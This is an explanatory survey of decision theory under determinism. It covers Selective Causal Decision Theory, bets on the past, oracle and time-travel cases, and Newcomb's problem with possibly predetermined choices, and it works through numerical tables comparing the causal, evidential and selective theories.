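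| EDT | Bet 2 | Bet 2 |

The strict standard still protects Suzie from certain loss, since Bet 1 is no longer certain to lose. But if her credences match the frequencies, she will lose an average of 89 cents each time she takes the bet, and she can work this out in advance.

### Seidenfeld's objection

Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to theories that give different advice in Newcomb's problem depending on whether the predictor is certain to be right or has a tiny chance of error. He thought such a small difference could not affect what the agent ought to do. Sandgren and Williamson recognise that a similar objection applies to the strict standard.

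In the bets on P, the change is abrupt. Let ε be Suzie's credence in P given that she takes Bet 1, and also her credence in P's falsity given that she takes Bet 2. When ε is zero, Bet 2 is better by $2. When ε is above zero, the two dropped outcomes count again at their full causal weights, and Bet 1 is better by $9. This $11 swing is the same whether ε is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Under EDT, Bet 2's advantage changes gradually. It is 2 − 22ε dollars, which shrinks steadily as ε grows and reaches zero when ε is 1/11.

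Sandgren and Williamson answer that a tiny loss of confidence can turn an impossible outcome into a possible one. Suzie is certain in the original case that she cannot win $10 lawfully, while in the variant she thinks it unlikely but possible. Causal theorists already count unlikely pairs, such as taking both boxes and finding the million, so they have reason to count this one too.

This explains why certainty could be a natural place to draw the line, but not why an outcome that is barely possible should again get the full weight of its column. The causal theorist's reason is that Suzie's act does not influence P, so her credence in P is the right weight whichever bet she takes. But in CDT, the same reason supports counting the $10 even when she is certain she will not get it. Someone who sets that reason aside when the outcome has credence zero, but relies on it when the credence is one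 in a billion, can justify the difference only by appealing to futility.

Setting a threshold moves the jump but doesn't remove it. Sandgren and Williamson ask what real difference there could be between a credence of 0.99 and one of 0.9899, and suggest that the threshold may be vague. A defender of the threshold can borrow philosophers' responses to similar puzzles about how many grains make a heap.

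A fixed threshold also ignores the size of the losses it excludes, and making the threshold vague does not fix this. If the possible loss on Bet 2 rises from $10 to $10,000, a threshold of 0.95 still excludes that loss, and the threshold standard still recommends that Suzie take Bet 2 to win $1. But V(Bet 2) is now 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, far below the −0.89 of Bet 1, so EDT rejects Bet 2. Ordinary CDT rejects it too, because Bet 1 is still better in both columns.

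### Knowledge and decision tables

The knowledge standard comes from *Knowledge, Bets and Interests* (Weatherson 2012), which discusses what justifies the use of a decision table. In Weatherson's example, a teacher presents a table with two states, and a student objects that there should be a third, in which a vengeful God punishes everyone who makes the choice the teacher favours. Weatherson answers that one may leave a state off the table if and only if the agent knows that it does not obtain. Sandgren and Williamson extend this rule from whole states to single act-state pairs.

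Weatherson argues for the rule mainly by eliminating its rivals. One rival lets us leave off only states with probability zero. People are certain of almost nothing, so under it we could hardly ever apply decision theory. Another rival lets us leave off any state whose omission would not change the decision. Weatherson rejects this one with a counterexample. Luc has $1,000 and can stake $10 on a roulette number, with a 1 in 38 chance of gaining $400. Given how little he values extra money, he should narrowly decline. He should also decline if he were certain to lose, so leaving out the possibility of winning would not change the decision. But a table without it would not show how close the decision is. At the same odds, he should accept a $1 stake.

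The obvious difficulty with letting agents rule out whatever they know will not happen is that people should not bet everything on what they know. Barry hears music from the park and knows that the musician is Beth. A genie then offers him $10 if it is Beth, with a thousand years of torture if it is not. If Barry may ignore the possibility that it is someone else, he should accept. Weatherson concludes that Barry no longer knows it is Beth once he has the offer. On this view, what an agent knows depends partly on the odds she faces, so she may be able to rule out an outcome at some odds but not at others, which a fixed threshold would not allow. Suzie might know that she would not lose Bet 2 when $10 is at stake, but not know this when $10,000 is at stake.

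*Against Weatherson on How to Frame a Decision Problem* (Blackson 2016) offers a counterexample. As *Reply to Blackson* (Weatherson 2016) describes it, a patient can take drug A, take drug B or do nothing. Both drugs relieve a minor complaint and both occasionally kill, but B does so much less often. If the patient knows that neither drug will kill her, she may leave death out of her decision table, and then the drugs look equally good, although she should clearly take B. Weatherson replies that she does not know that A will not kill her, even if she would have known this had B not existed. So adding an option can change which outcomes of the other options an agent may ignore. His book *Knowledge* (2024) still defends the general view that people can take what they know as given in all practical inquiries.

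In the 0.99 variant, a causal theorist who adopts both Weatherson's rule for tables and his theory of belief gets the same advice as under the strict standard. On that theory, someone believes a proposition only if taking it as given would not change her answer to any relevant question, including which of two acts is better. By ordinary causal values, Suzie favours Bet 1. If she takes it as given that P or its falsity determines her choice, she excludes the outcomes this rules out and favours Bet 2. Because her answer changes, she does not count as believing that her choice is determined, so she does not know it and must leave every outcome in the table. By evidential values she favours Bet 2 either way, so nothing prevents her from knowing that her choice is determined.

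### Oracles, time travellers and God

Sandgren and Williamson treat an outcome as excluded if it would violate the laws of nature, but they allow that there may be other grounds for excluding one. If an oracle or a time traveller tells you that you will die in tomorrow's battle, you might disregard the outcomes in which you survive. If you know that God has foreordained that you will not win a bet, the fact that you win it in some other possible world is no reason to bet. They take no position on such cases.

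Why an outcome is ruled out makes no difference to avoiding certain loss. The bookie who exploited Simone needed only that she had credence zero in accepting the bet with H true and still gave the prize positive weight. But Sandgren and Williamson's reason applies only to some sources of this certainty. They say that trying to win is futile when facts outside the agent's influence guarantee that she will not. The laws of nature, the distant past and a divine decree are such facts, but a prophecy that depends on what the agent does is not.

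In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) includes this dependence in his definition. A belief about the future counts as foreknowledge only if the events it concerns caused it. He argues that foreknowledge in this sense poses no new problem for CDT, and one of his main examples exactly fits our definition of a ruled-out outcome.

Santa has put a toy in one wrapped gift and coal in another. One gift is for you and the other is for your sister. You are about to put a sticker on one of them, and an oracle tells you that the gift you sticker will hold the toy. You still think you might sticker either gift and that either might hold the toy, but you have ruled out stickering your own gift and finding coal in it, and stickering your sister's and finding the toy in yours. If the toy is worth 100 to you, the exclusion rule assigns 100 to stickering your own gift and 0 to stickering your sister's.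 CDT ranks them equally because the sticker does not change what is in either gift.

Christopher Hitchcock agrees with the exclusion rule here. Gallow explains that, on Hitchcock's proposal, an agent should take account of her ordinary evidence, then suppose that she performs the act, and only then take account of the foreknowledge. If you start with even credences and suppose that you sticker your own gift, it is equally likely to hold the toy or coal. When you then add the prophecy that the stickered gift holds the toy, you rule out coal. If you instead suppose that you sticker your sister's gift, the same steps make you certain that the toy is hers.

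Gallow thinks this is the same mistake as one-boxing. The sticker controls your credence that you have the toy, but not whether you have it. He imagines a sister who wants you to have the toy and would pay $90 to put the sticker on your gift. If you could see inside the packages, you would think she was wasting her money.

The test for certain loss gives the opposite result. Suppose that if you sticker your sister's gift, you also take a side bet that wins you $3 if the toy is in your own gift and loses you $1 if it is not. If your credence that the toy is yours is 0.5, CDT values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = $1 and recommends stickering her gift. But you are certain that if you sticker her gift, you will lose $1. Winning would not break any law, and no fact outside your influence rules it out, because the oracle would have spoken differently if you had been going to put the sticker elsewhere.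 An agent who wants to avoid certain loss should exclude the win, but she cannot give Sandgren and Williamson's reason.

In another case, excluding foreseen outcomes causes a serious problem. A pauper faces a battle that she has a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance of surviving without it, but the armour would cost all her savings. An oracle tells her that she will survive, so she knows that she will, but not that she will survive whatever she does. With Gallow's figures, surviving is worth 110 if she keeps her savings and 100 if she has spent them. If she excludes the outcomes in which she dies, not buying the armour is therefore the better option. EDT gives the same result. But if she buys the armour and lives, it will probably have saved her life, and Gallow thinks that she should buy it.

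CDT's recommendation depends on her credence that she will buy. Gallow calculates that buying has the higher causal value if this credence is above 1/5, and that not buying does otherwise. He regards this sensitivity to self-prediction as a real fault in CDT, but one that also arises without foreknowledge.

CDT can handle some prophecies without an exclusion rule. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle says that the coin will land tails. If the columns specify only the chances, buying seems to be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, and CDT recommends a ticket that the agent knows will lose. Gallow replies that buying the ticket does not affect the coin, so we should hold the result fixed when we evaluate buying it. If the columns are instead heads and tails, the agent's credence in heads is zero after the prophecy, so the whole heads column drops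 out and CDT values the ticket at −$50.

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Huw Price (2011) points out that Lewis let evidence from a crystal ball override known chances when an agent forms her credences, and argues that this conflicts with Lewis's own causal decision theory. Price proposes tying causation to the evidence that guides an agent's choices. Gallow notes that, in the case of the gifts, Price would say that putting the sticker on your own gift causes Santa to have given you the toy. CDT then agrees with EDT because the causal facts are different from what they seemed. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) argue that causal theorists face a dilemma if the facts in Newcomb's problem could be non-standard in this way.

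A visit from a time traveller rules out only futures that do not lead to the visit, so it can rule out less than it seems to. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, discuss a case of Nikk Effingham's in which his future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports a nuclear war. The war need not happen, even though the past can't be changed, because someone could deceive the present Effingham into believing that a war had happened, poison him with polonium and send him back. Effingham concludes that it is rational to arrange this. Bourne and Caddick Bourne do not find his argument compelling, and hold that causal theorists can keep their usual advice even in cases of time travel.

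### Acts the agent is certain she will not perform

A prophecy can also concern the agent's own choice. In an example Gallow takes from Reuben Stern, an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Smoking blackens lungs, which can lead to cancer. If you are certain that nothing else could blacken yours, you must also be certain that you will smoke. Stern thinks you should hold the prophecy fixed when you consider what each act would bring about, so you might as well enjoy the cigarette. Gallow replies that smoking may kill you. He thinks that if you find yourself deciding not to smoke, you should take this as evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you misremember what she said.

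If you remain certain, your credence that you will abstain is zero, and the ratio formula for the credence in a state K given that you abstain becomes 0/0. EDT then leaves the value of abstaining undefined. This happens even in a trivial choice. If you can take either $1 or $100, and you are certain that you will take the $100, EDT with the ratio formula doesn't rank taking the $1 as worse. Gallow finds a similar gap in Stern's theory, which requires you to suppose that you take only the $1 while holding fixed that you take the $100.

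This is why the definition of a ruled-out outcome requires positive credence in the act. Otherwise, an agent who was certain she would not perform an act would have ruled out all of its outcomes, leaving none to give any weight to. A standard based on the laws avoids this problem. Suppose Simone is certain that she will decline, but still has credence 0.01 that H is false. She knows that accepting with H true would break the laws, while accepting with H false would not. So she can exclude the outcome in which she gets the car and value accepting at −$10. CDT still values accepting at $9,899.90, and EDT does not assign it a value.

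EDT therefore needs a further rule. One option is to treat conditional credence as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so that Simone can be certain that H is false given that she accepts, even though she is certain that she won't accept. Another is to use the value an act approaches as the agent's credence that she will perform it shrinks towards zero. For Simone this limit is −10, since V(accept) is −10 whenever her credence that she accepts is positive. With three or more states there may be no unique limit, because the limit can depend on how her credences in the remaining states shrink.

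### Credences about one's own acts

Some philosophers think that an agent who is deliberating cannot rationally have any credences about what she will do. Isaac Levi said that deliberation crowds out prediction. One argument for this view, due to Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, links credences to betting rates. Suppose someone offers you a bet that you will go for a walk this afternoon. You can win by going for a walk, so whether you accept depends on the prize and on how much you mind walking. The odds you would accept therefore don't measure how likely you think the walk is. Levi and Spohn also argue that credences about your own choice would be useless for making it.

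Wlodek Rabinowicz critically examines both arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, and Levi defends the thesis against him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Hájek also rejects the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He argues that if it were true, agents would have gaps in their credences whenever they deliberated, and that these gaps would cause trouble for the ratio formula and for conditionalization. Liu and Price defend a version of the thesis, arguing that it follows from the special access an agent has to her own present mental states.

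If the thesis is true, EDT cannot use the ratio formula for any act, and an agent who is still deliberating has no ruled-out outcomes in the sense defined here. The thesis also affects CDT in Simone's case. Although CDT's formula contains only credences in states, the states in her case settle what she will do. A credence of 0.99 in H commits her to a credence of at least 0.99 that she will decline, so she cannot have that credence in H if she cannot have a credence about declining.

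Part of the thesis's appeal is that an act should not become more or less advisable because the agent thinks she is likely to perform it. A reply quoted in the blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) accepts this, but holds that instead of banning credences about acts, we need only keep an act's own probability out of the calculation of its expected utility. For Simone, EDT meets this condition, since accepting is worth −$10 at any positive credence that she will accept. CDT meets it only in form, because although her credence that she will accept does not appear in the causal formula, it fixes her credence in H if she declines just when H is true. The causal value of accepting then falls towards −$10 as she grows surer that she will accept.

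## Leaving outcomes out and rescaling: Selective Causal Decision Theory

Anyone who adopts the exclusion rule must also reassign the weight of the excluded outcomes. Sandgren and Williamson divide it among the act's remaining outcomes in proportion to the agent's credences, and otherwise calculate as causal decision theorists do. They call the result Selective Causal Decision Theory (SDT). They defend it by arguing that a conditional about what an act would achieve can be true without giving the agent a reason to perform the act.

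### The three steps

First, the agent marks the act-state pairs that are not worth taking seriously. In the simplest cases, these are the pairs she is certain would break the laws of nature.

Second, she works out a separate set of credences for each act. Let D be the proposition that one of the states she has marked for act A obtains. When she evaluates A, her credence in a state K becomes

Cr_A(K) = Cr(K | not D).

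She sets her credence in each marked state to zero and divides the others by their total. In the earlier example, the credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the act is incompatible with the first state, so SDT gives the weights 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

Third, she uses these credences to calculate the causal expected utility of each act:

U_R(A) = Σ Cr_A(K) · u(A,K).

She may perform A if it has at least one live outcome and no other act has a higher value.

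If an agent marks nothing, her rescaled credences are her ordinary ones and SDT agrees with CDT. This is usually the case even for someone convinced of determinism. When she wonders whether to take an umbrella, she may be sure that one of her two options would break the laws of nature, given the past, but she doesn't know which one, so she has nothing to mark. Simone can mark a pair because she knows what she would be determined to do if the proposition she is betting on were true.

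The requirement of a live outcome matters when an agent is certain that she is determined not to perform some act. She then marks every state for that act, which leaves nothing to condition on, so the act has no value. SDT does not permit such an act, which avoids a gap in the theory but can give odd results. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and is certain that the past and the laws determine that she will take the $1. She must mark every outcome of taking the $100, so SDT permits only taking the $1. It is hard to believe that she ought to take the $1, though Sandgren and Williamson could reply that trying for the $100 would be futile.

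### True counterfactuals that give no reason to act

Simone might argue that she should bet because H is very probably true and, if H is true, she would win the car if she bet. Sandgren and Williamson accept both premises but deny that the conditional about the car is relevant to her choice.

They start from the idea that we care about acts as means. An act's bringing about some outcome matters only insofar as it shows that the act is a good way of getting that outcome. Suppose the agent is certain that facts outside her influence prevent the act and the outcome from both being actual. Then it is futile for her to try to get the outcome by performing the act. Getting it in some other possible world, with different laws, gives her no reason for or against the act.

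Simone is unsure about H, but she is certain that she will not bet and win, whether H is true or false. Betting to get the car would mean acting in the hope that the laws were different, which Sandgren and Williamson call wishful.

By the same reasoning, most counterfactuals remain relevant. A gambler at roulette does not think that any result of the spin is incompatible with her betting, so what she would win if she bet is relevant. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, it is both true and relevant that the agent would do better by taking both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson therefore still judge acts by what those acts would bring about, but first remove some of the counterfactuals. Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* holds that an agent should evaluate an action by the outcomes that would be likely if she performed it. Without a restriction of this kind, that standard would count the car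 in favour of Simone's betting, since she would very probably win it if she bet.

Many compatibilists, who hold that people can choose freely even if determinism is true, would say that Simone is able to bet although she is determined not to. Some of them base this ability on what she would do if she chose differently. Sandgren and Williamson are happy to agree that she is able to bet, but they distinguish being able to do something that would involve a breach of the laws from having a good reason to do it in order to bring about such a breach.

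A causal theorist can still resist the argument at its first step by saying that the conditional about the car does show that betting is a good means, because it describes what betting would achieve if H is true, and Simone thinks H is very likely. Sandgren and Williamson need the stronger claim that a means is no good to an agent who is certain that it will not actually work. They support that claim partly with their verdicts in particular cases.

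### Dropping a cell instead of a column

Because CDT gives every outcome in a column the same weight, it can drop one of them only by dropping the whole column.

Deleting a whole column doesn't help Suzie with her bets on the past. She wants to leave out the $10 that Bet 1 pays if P is true. But if she deletes the column for P, she also loses the $1 that Bet 2 pays there, which is the only outcome of Bet 2 she hasn't ruled out. In the remaining column, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth −$10. If she deletes the other column instead, they are worth $10 and $1. CDT recommends Bet 1 either way. If she deletes both columns, she has no outcomes left to compare.

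SDT drops only the two ruled-out outcomes, so it prefers Bet 2 even though Bet 1 pays more in both columns. It can violate causal dominance in this way because the two acts have different rescaled credences. Causal dominance still holds between any two acts whose ruled-out outcomes fall in the same states, since their rescaled credences are then the same.

### An agent who is unsure of determinism

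Suzie was certain that something outside her influence determined her choice. Sandgren and Williamson also describe an agent who has some credence that determinism is false and must choose between A1 and A2. State P determines that she takes A2, state Q determines that she takes A1, and state R determines nothing. Sandgren and Williamson don't specify her credences, so the ones in this table are only an example.

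| | P (0.5) | Q (0.49) | R (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 (marked) | 1 | 10 |
| A2 | 2 | −10 (marked) | −10 |

To evaluate A1, she drops P and divides her credences in Q and R by 0.5, which gives 0.98 and 0.02. To evaluate A2, she drops Q and divides her credences in P and R by 0.51, which gives about 0.98 and 0.02 again. So

U_R(A1) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18

U_R(A2) = (0.5/0.51) × 2 + (0.01/0.51) × (−10) ≈ 1.76.

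SDT recommends A2. The ordinary causal values are

U(A1) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.49 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.59

U(A2) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.49 × (−10) + 0.01 × (−10) = −4.0.

Most of the 5.59 comes from the 10 that A1 would yield in P, where the agent is certain that she does not take A1. Nearly all of A2's apparent loss comes from Q, where she is certain that she does not take A2. CDT recommends A1 whatever her credences are, because A1 is better in every column.

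SDT's advice does depend on her credences. Suppose she keeps credence 0.5 in P and shifts some of the rest from Q to R. With 0.05 in R, A1 is worth 1.90 and A2 about 0.91, so she should take A1. The two acts have equal value when her credence in R is about 0.024. This threshold is low because A1 is better by 20 in R, where nothing determines her choice, while A2's live outcome is better than A1's by only 1 if something does.

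The change is also gradual. As her credence in R falls towards zero, the values of A1 and A2 approach 1 and 2, the values they would have if she were certain that her choice was determined. The sudden jump that was a problem for the strict standard when Suzie doubted whether P determined her choice doesn't occur here, because the agent's doubt has its own column and she can still mark the other two pairs with certainty.

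### Three acts, with one excluded in each state

In the cases so far, a state that excludes one act also determines that the agent performs the other. Some causal theorists, including J. Howard Sobel and James Joyce, therefore reply that such an agent has no genuine decision to make, so CDT gives her no bad advice. Sandgren and Williamson designed a three-act case that this reply does not cover. State P excludes only A1, Q excludes only A2, and R excludes only A3.

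| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 (marked) | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 (marked) | 10 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 (marked as live) | 0 (marked) |

The agent excludes only the three pairs on the diagonal: A1 in P, A2 in Q and A3 in R. All the other outcomes are live, including the 10 that A3 yields in Q. So A1 is certain to yield 0, while A2 and A3 are each certain to yield 10. SDT assigns the acts these values and permits either A2 or A3.

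CDT recommends A1 if the agent is confident enough of P. With credence 1/3 in each state, the causal values are about 33.3 for A1 and 6.7 for each of the other options. If she divides the rest of her credence equally between Q and R, A1 has the highest causal value whenever her credence in P is above 1/19.

Sobel and Joyce cannot dismiss this case as they dismiss Suzie's, because every state leaves the agent two acts to choose between. A defender of their reply might say that she does face a choice, but will find out which one only when she learns the state. If P is true, for example, she was choosing between A2 and A3 all along. Sandgren and Williamson answer that this gives her no usable advice, since she cannot tell while deliberating which acts are open. Under SDT she does not need to know this, because she evaluates each act using the states compatible with it and compares the results.

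She also can't avoid the problem by deleting columns, since each column contains one excluded outcome and two live ones. The case is evidence for the exclusion rule, but it leaves open whether the remaining credences should keep their original ratios, as they do in SDT. Each act's live outcomes have the same value, so any way of dividing the weight between them gives 0, 10 and 10.

Deliberation does not solve CDT's problem here either. Sandgren and Williamson suppose that the agent starts with credence 1/3 in each state, and that each act would rule out one state and leave the other two equally likely. Under Joyce's account of deliberation, she settles on a credence of 1/19 in P and 9/19 in each of Q and R. All three acts then have a causal value of 100/19, or about 5.26, and she is 17/19 (almost 90%) confident that she will take A1, the one act that is certain to pay nothing.

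### The causalist who accepts the losing bet

Some causal theorists, whom Sandgren and Williamson call die-hard causalists, think that Simone should bet. Sandgren and Williamson reply that this view is counterintuitive, which counts against it if we want our theories to fit our considered judgments about cases. They add that die-hards must explain why betting is not wishful, given that it could have a good result only if something broke the laws. But they concede that if the die-hards are right, ordinary CDT already tells agents what to do under determinism and needs no repair.

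McNamara holds in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that almost everyone can agree that CDT's recommendations in such cases are irrational. In one of his examples, an agent may accept or decline a bet that wins $1 if the past and the laws of nature determine that she accepts, and loses $1 if they don't. She is certain of determinism, so she is certain that she will win if she accepts. But if she can't influence whether the past and the laws determine that she accepts, and her credence that they do is 0.3, CDT values accepting at 0.3 − 0.7 = −$0.40 and recommends declining. SDT excludes the loss and values accepting at $1. A die-hard defender of CDT therefore has to defend declining a certain gain as well as accepting a certain loss.

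He could reply that these situations are too strange for our intuitions to be reliable. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, mentions this reply but prefers a different theory of counterfactuals. Gallow comes closest to the die-hards when he discusses an agent who is certain both that the universe began in a particular way and that nothing ever violates its deterministic laws. One bet pays her $10 if both claims are true and nothing otherwise, while the other pays $1 if both are true and $11 otherwise. She is certain that the first bet will pay more, but Gallow says it is unclear which she should take, and he denies that the case threatens CDT. She controls neither the beginning of the universe nor the laws, but he thinks she might control whether both claims are true. If she doesn't control that, he agrees that taking the second bet is irrational.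 This doubt about what she controls does not help with Simone, whose bet is on the past alone.

The die-hard's best answer to the charge of wishful thinking is that Simone need not hope for a breach of the laws. She is confident of H, and she knows what she would get if H were true and she bet. In Suzie's case he can add that Bet 1 is better whether or not P is true. He can't say the same of A1 in the three-act case, because A2 pays more in R and A3 pays more in Q. His only reason to choose A1 is the 100 it pays in P, and he would have the agent give up a certain 10 for it even though she is certain she will not get it. This does not refute him, but he has to accept it as a consequence of his view.

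### How finely to divide the states

A more serious difficulty for SDT comes from Kment, who agrees that CDT goes wrong about bets on the past but thinks that SDT repairs only some of them. In his example, someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 0.6 chance of landing tails, and the agent doesn't know how it landed. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world and the actual laws determine that she does not raise her arm. If she raises it, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she does not, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, and the coin is independent of P and of her choice. With credence 0.5 in P, her table is this:

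| | P, heads (0.2) | P, tails (0.3) | Not P, heads (0.2) | Not P, tails (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $1 (marked) | $1 (marked) | $1 | $0 |
| Don't raise arm | $0 | $1 | $0 (marked) | $0 (marked) |

If she raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If she doesn't, P is true and she wins if it landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6. Kment concludes that she should not raise her arm. Rescaling the credences in this table also gives 0.4 and 0.6.

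But these four columns are not the ones Sandgren and Williamson use. They define a dependency hypothesis by what each act would yield, and rule out any finer division. The two heads columns have the same payoffs, so they count as one state with a credence of 0.4. Each act is lawfully possible in that state, so the agent marks neither. The values then become

U_R(raise) = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.57

U_R(don't raise) = 0.3/(0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.43,

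and SDT recommends raising her arm. Kment reaches the same verdict by a slightly different calculation. He takes SDT to exclude an outcome such as winning $1 only if the agent could not lawfully get it by that act in any way at all. Since she could lawfully win or lose with either act, nothing drops out, and the values are 0.7 and 0.3.

Combining columns with the same payoffs makes no difference in CDT but can make a large one in SDT, because it can turn an excluded outcome into a live one. In the case of uncertain determinism, suppose that A2 pays 1.99 in R instead of −10. A1's value in SDT is then 1.18 and A2's is almost 2, so SDT recommends A2. If A2 pays 2 in R, however, P and R have the same payoffs and become a single state, in which A1 is lawfully possible. Under the strict standard, the agent can no longer exclude the 10 that A1 pays there, so A1's value rises to 5.59 and SDT recommends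 A1, even though the only payoff that improved was A2's.

Sandgren and Williamson could avoid both results by dividing the states further, until each act would break the laws in every possibility within a state or in none. But an agent who is certain of determinism could divide the states of Newcomb's problem in the same way, and would then have outcomes to exclude there too. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that SDT can recommend taking both boxes in every version of that problem.

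## Newcomb's problem when the choice may be predetermined

In the usual two-column table for Newcomb's problem, an agent who is only 99% confident in the predictor rules out no outcomes. But suppose she also thinks that the past and the laws of nature may already determine how many boxes she will take. She can then divide each column into three, according to whether the past and the laws make her take one box, make her take both, or leave her choice open. In some of the new columns one of her acts is impossible, so the table now contains outcomes she has ruled out. Toby Solomon argued, before his reply to Sandgren and Williamson, that such tables create a problem for causal decision theory in general.

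### The predetermination problem

In some states, the past and the laws of nature determine that the agent takes both boxes. She can't take only one box in such a state, so the table's entry for that combination has no outcome to which we could assign a utility. She can say how much she would dislike finding the box empty, but there is no sensible utility for the contradiction of taking only one box when it is determined that she takes both.

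The reasoning behind two-boxing still gives this pair a positive weight. The state concerns only the past and the laws, which her act doesn't influence. If she has credence 0.45 in it, a causal theorist should weight it by 0.45 for both acts, just as he gives the million the same weight for both. The expected utility of one-boxing then includes 0.45 times an undefined number, so the whole sum is undefined. States that determine one-boxing make the expected utility of two-boxing undefined in the same way, so CDT can't rank the two acts. Any positive credence in such states causes the problem.

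Solomon points out that the problem concerns whether the agent's particular choice is predetermined, not whether determinism is true in general. Chance events elsewhere in the universe don't help if her own choice may already be settled. Treating her decisions as the options, instead of her bodily movements, doesn't help either, because the past could determine her decision too.

The problem arises because the past guarantees that she will take both boxes, not merely because she will take them. If she will take both but nothing in the past guarantees it, a causal theorist can say that taking one box would make this description of the future false, so the description gets no weight when she evaluates one-boxing. He can't say this about a past that guarantees two-boxing, because she has no influence over the past.

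Pruss (2010), in the blog post *causal decision theory and determinism*, had already noticed the undefined utilities. He holds that a deliberating agent tries to estimate what each act is worth under the true dependency hypothesis, and that in a deterministic world one of these two values does not exist. He concludes that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate, and that someone who merely takes it seriously also faces a difficulty. Solomon regards the problem as a challenge to causal theorists rather than a refutation, and describes three ways to meet it, each with a drawback.

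### Three ways out

An agent could always assume, for the purpose of deciding, that her choice is not predetermined. She would then evaluate both acts using only the states that leave her choice open, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000 as usual. Solomon finds this assumption in Joyce's claim that an agent whose choice is determined has no decision to make. But an agent who assumes this must set aside a possibility that her evidence supports, and no ordinary person could have evidence that rules it out.

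Assuming that a choice is not predetermined can matter a great deal when the payoffs depend on whether determinism is true. In an example that Kment directs at Joyce, an agent who is very confident of determinism has to bet for or against it. Betting for it pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. If she assumes that her choice is not predetermined, she must assume that determinism is false, and on that assumption she should risk $1,000,000 to win $1.

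Another way to avoid undefined utilities is to give inconsistent pairs zero weight, as the exclusion rule requires, so that these utilities drop out of the sum. Solomon attributes versions of CDT with this feature to John Cantwell and Dorothy Edgington, and SDT has it too. But a state that determines two-boxing then has positive weight when the agent evaluates two-boxing and zero weight when she evaluates one-boxing, although neither act influences it. The argument for two-boxing relied on never changing a state's weight between acts that don't influence it. Someone who allows such changes has given up the general reason for taking both boxes, and whether she still takes them depends on which states she moves the weight to.

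The remaining option is to assign the missing utilities according to what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In a state where the past determines that she takes both boxes, if she had taken one, a small violation of that state's laws would have occurred and she would have received whatever was in the opaque box. The imagined world has slightly different laws, since nothing can violate the laws of its own world. This is the most natural reading of Lewis's theory, and it always favours two-boxing. But it counts outcomes that the agent is certain will not occur, and so it recommends Bet 1 to Suzie in Ahmed's case.

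### Six states

Assigning credences to the states shows how much depends on how the inconsistent pairs are treated. The credences and results below are illustrative and do not come from Solomon or the other authors.

Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that the past and the laws determine her choice, split evenly between one-boxing and two-boxing. In the determined states, the predictor is right 99% of the time. In the states that leave her choice open, the two predictions are equally likely.

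| What the past and the laws determine | Prediction | Credence | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither act | One box | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Neither act | Both boxes | 0.05 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxing | One box | 0.0045 | inconsistent | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | Both boxes | 0.4455 | inconsistent | $1,000 |
| One-boxing | One box | 0.4455 | $1,000,000 | inconsistent |
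| One-boxing | Both boxes | 0.0045 | $0 | inconsistent |

If she considers only the two open states, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. If she keeps all six states and assigns each inconsistent pair the outcome that would have happened, she gets the same two values, because her total credence that the million is in the box is 0.5.

Now suppose she drops the inconsistent pairs and rescales her other credences, as SDT would if these six states were the right ones. For one-boxing, the remaining credences add up to 0.55, and in 0.4955 of that the million is in the box:

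One-boxing: (0.05 + 0.4455)/0.55 × 1,000,000 ≈ $900,900

Two-boxing: (0.05 + 0.0045)/0.55 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 ≈ $100,100

She should take one box, which is better by a wide margin than taking both. When she evaluates one-boxing, she leaves out the states that determine two-boxing, and the opaque box is empty in nearly all of those. When she evaluates two-boxing, she leaves out the states that determine one-boxing, where the opaque box is nearly always full.

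She does not need to be confident of predetermination for this to happen. If d is her credence in it, still split evenly, the values are

One-boxing: 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.01d)/(2 − d)

Two-boxing: 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.99d)/(2 − d) + 1,000.

| Credence in predetermination | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $502,462 | $498,538 |
| 0.1 | $525,789 | $475,211 |
| 0.5 | $663,333 | $337,667 |
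| 0.9 | $900,909 | $100,091 |
| 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxing is better once d, the probability that the agent's choice is predetermined, passes about 0.2%. Someone who follows this method and still wants to take both boxes must therefore be at least 99.8% sure that nothing has settled her choice. Even a predictor barely better than chance can be good enough. When d is 90%, one-boxing is better if the predictor is right more than 50.06% of the time in the states where her choice is predetermined.

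### Where the removed weight goes

Rescaling is only one way to redistribute the weight of the inconsistent pairs. Solomon describes another, which divides the weight of each inconsistent pair equally between the consistent pairs that have the same act and the same prediction. When the agent evaluates one-boxing, the 0.0045 for a mistaken prediction of one-boxing goes to the two consistent pairs in which the predictor predicted one-boxing. The 0.4455 for a correct prediction of two-boxing goes to the two in which he predicted two-boxing.

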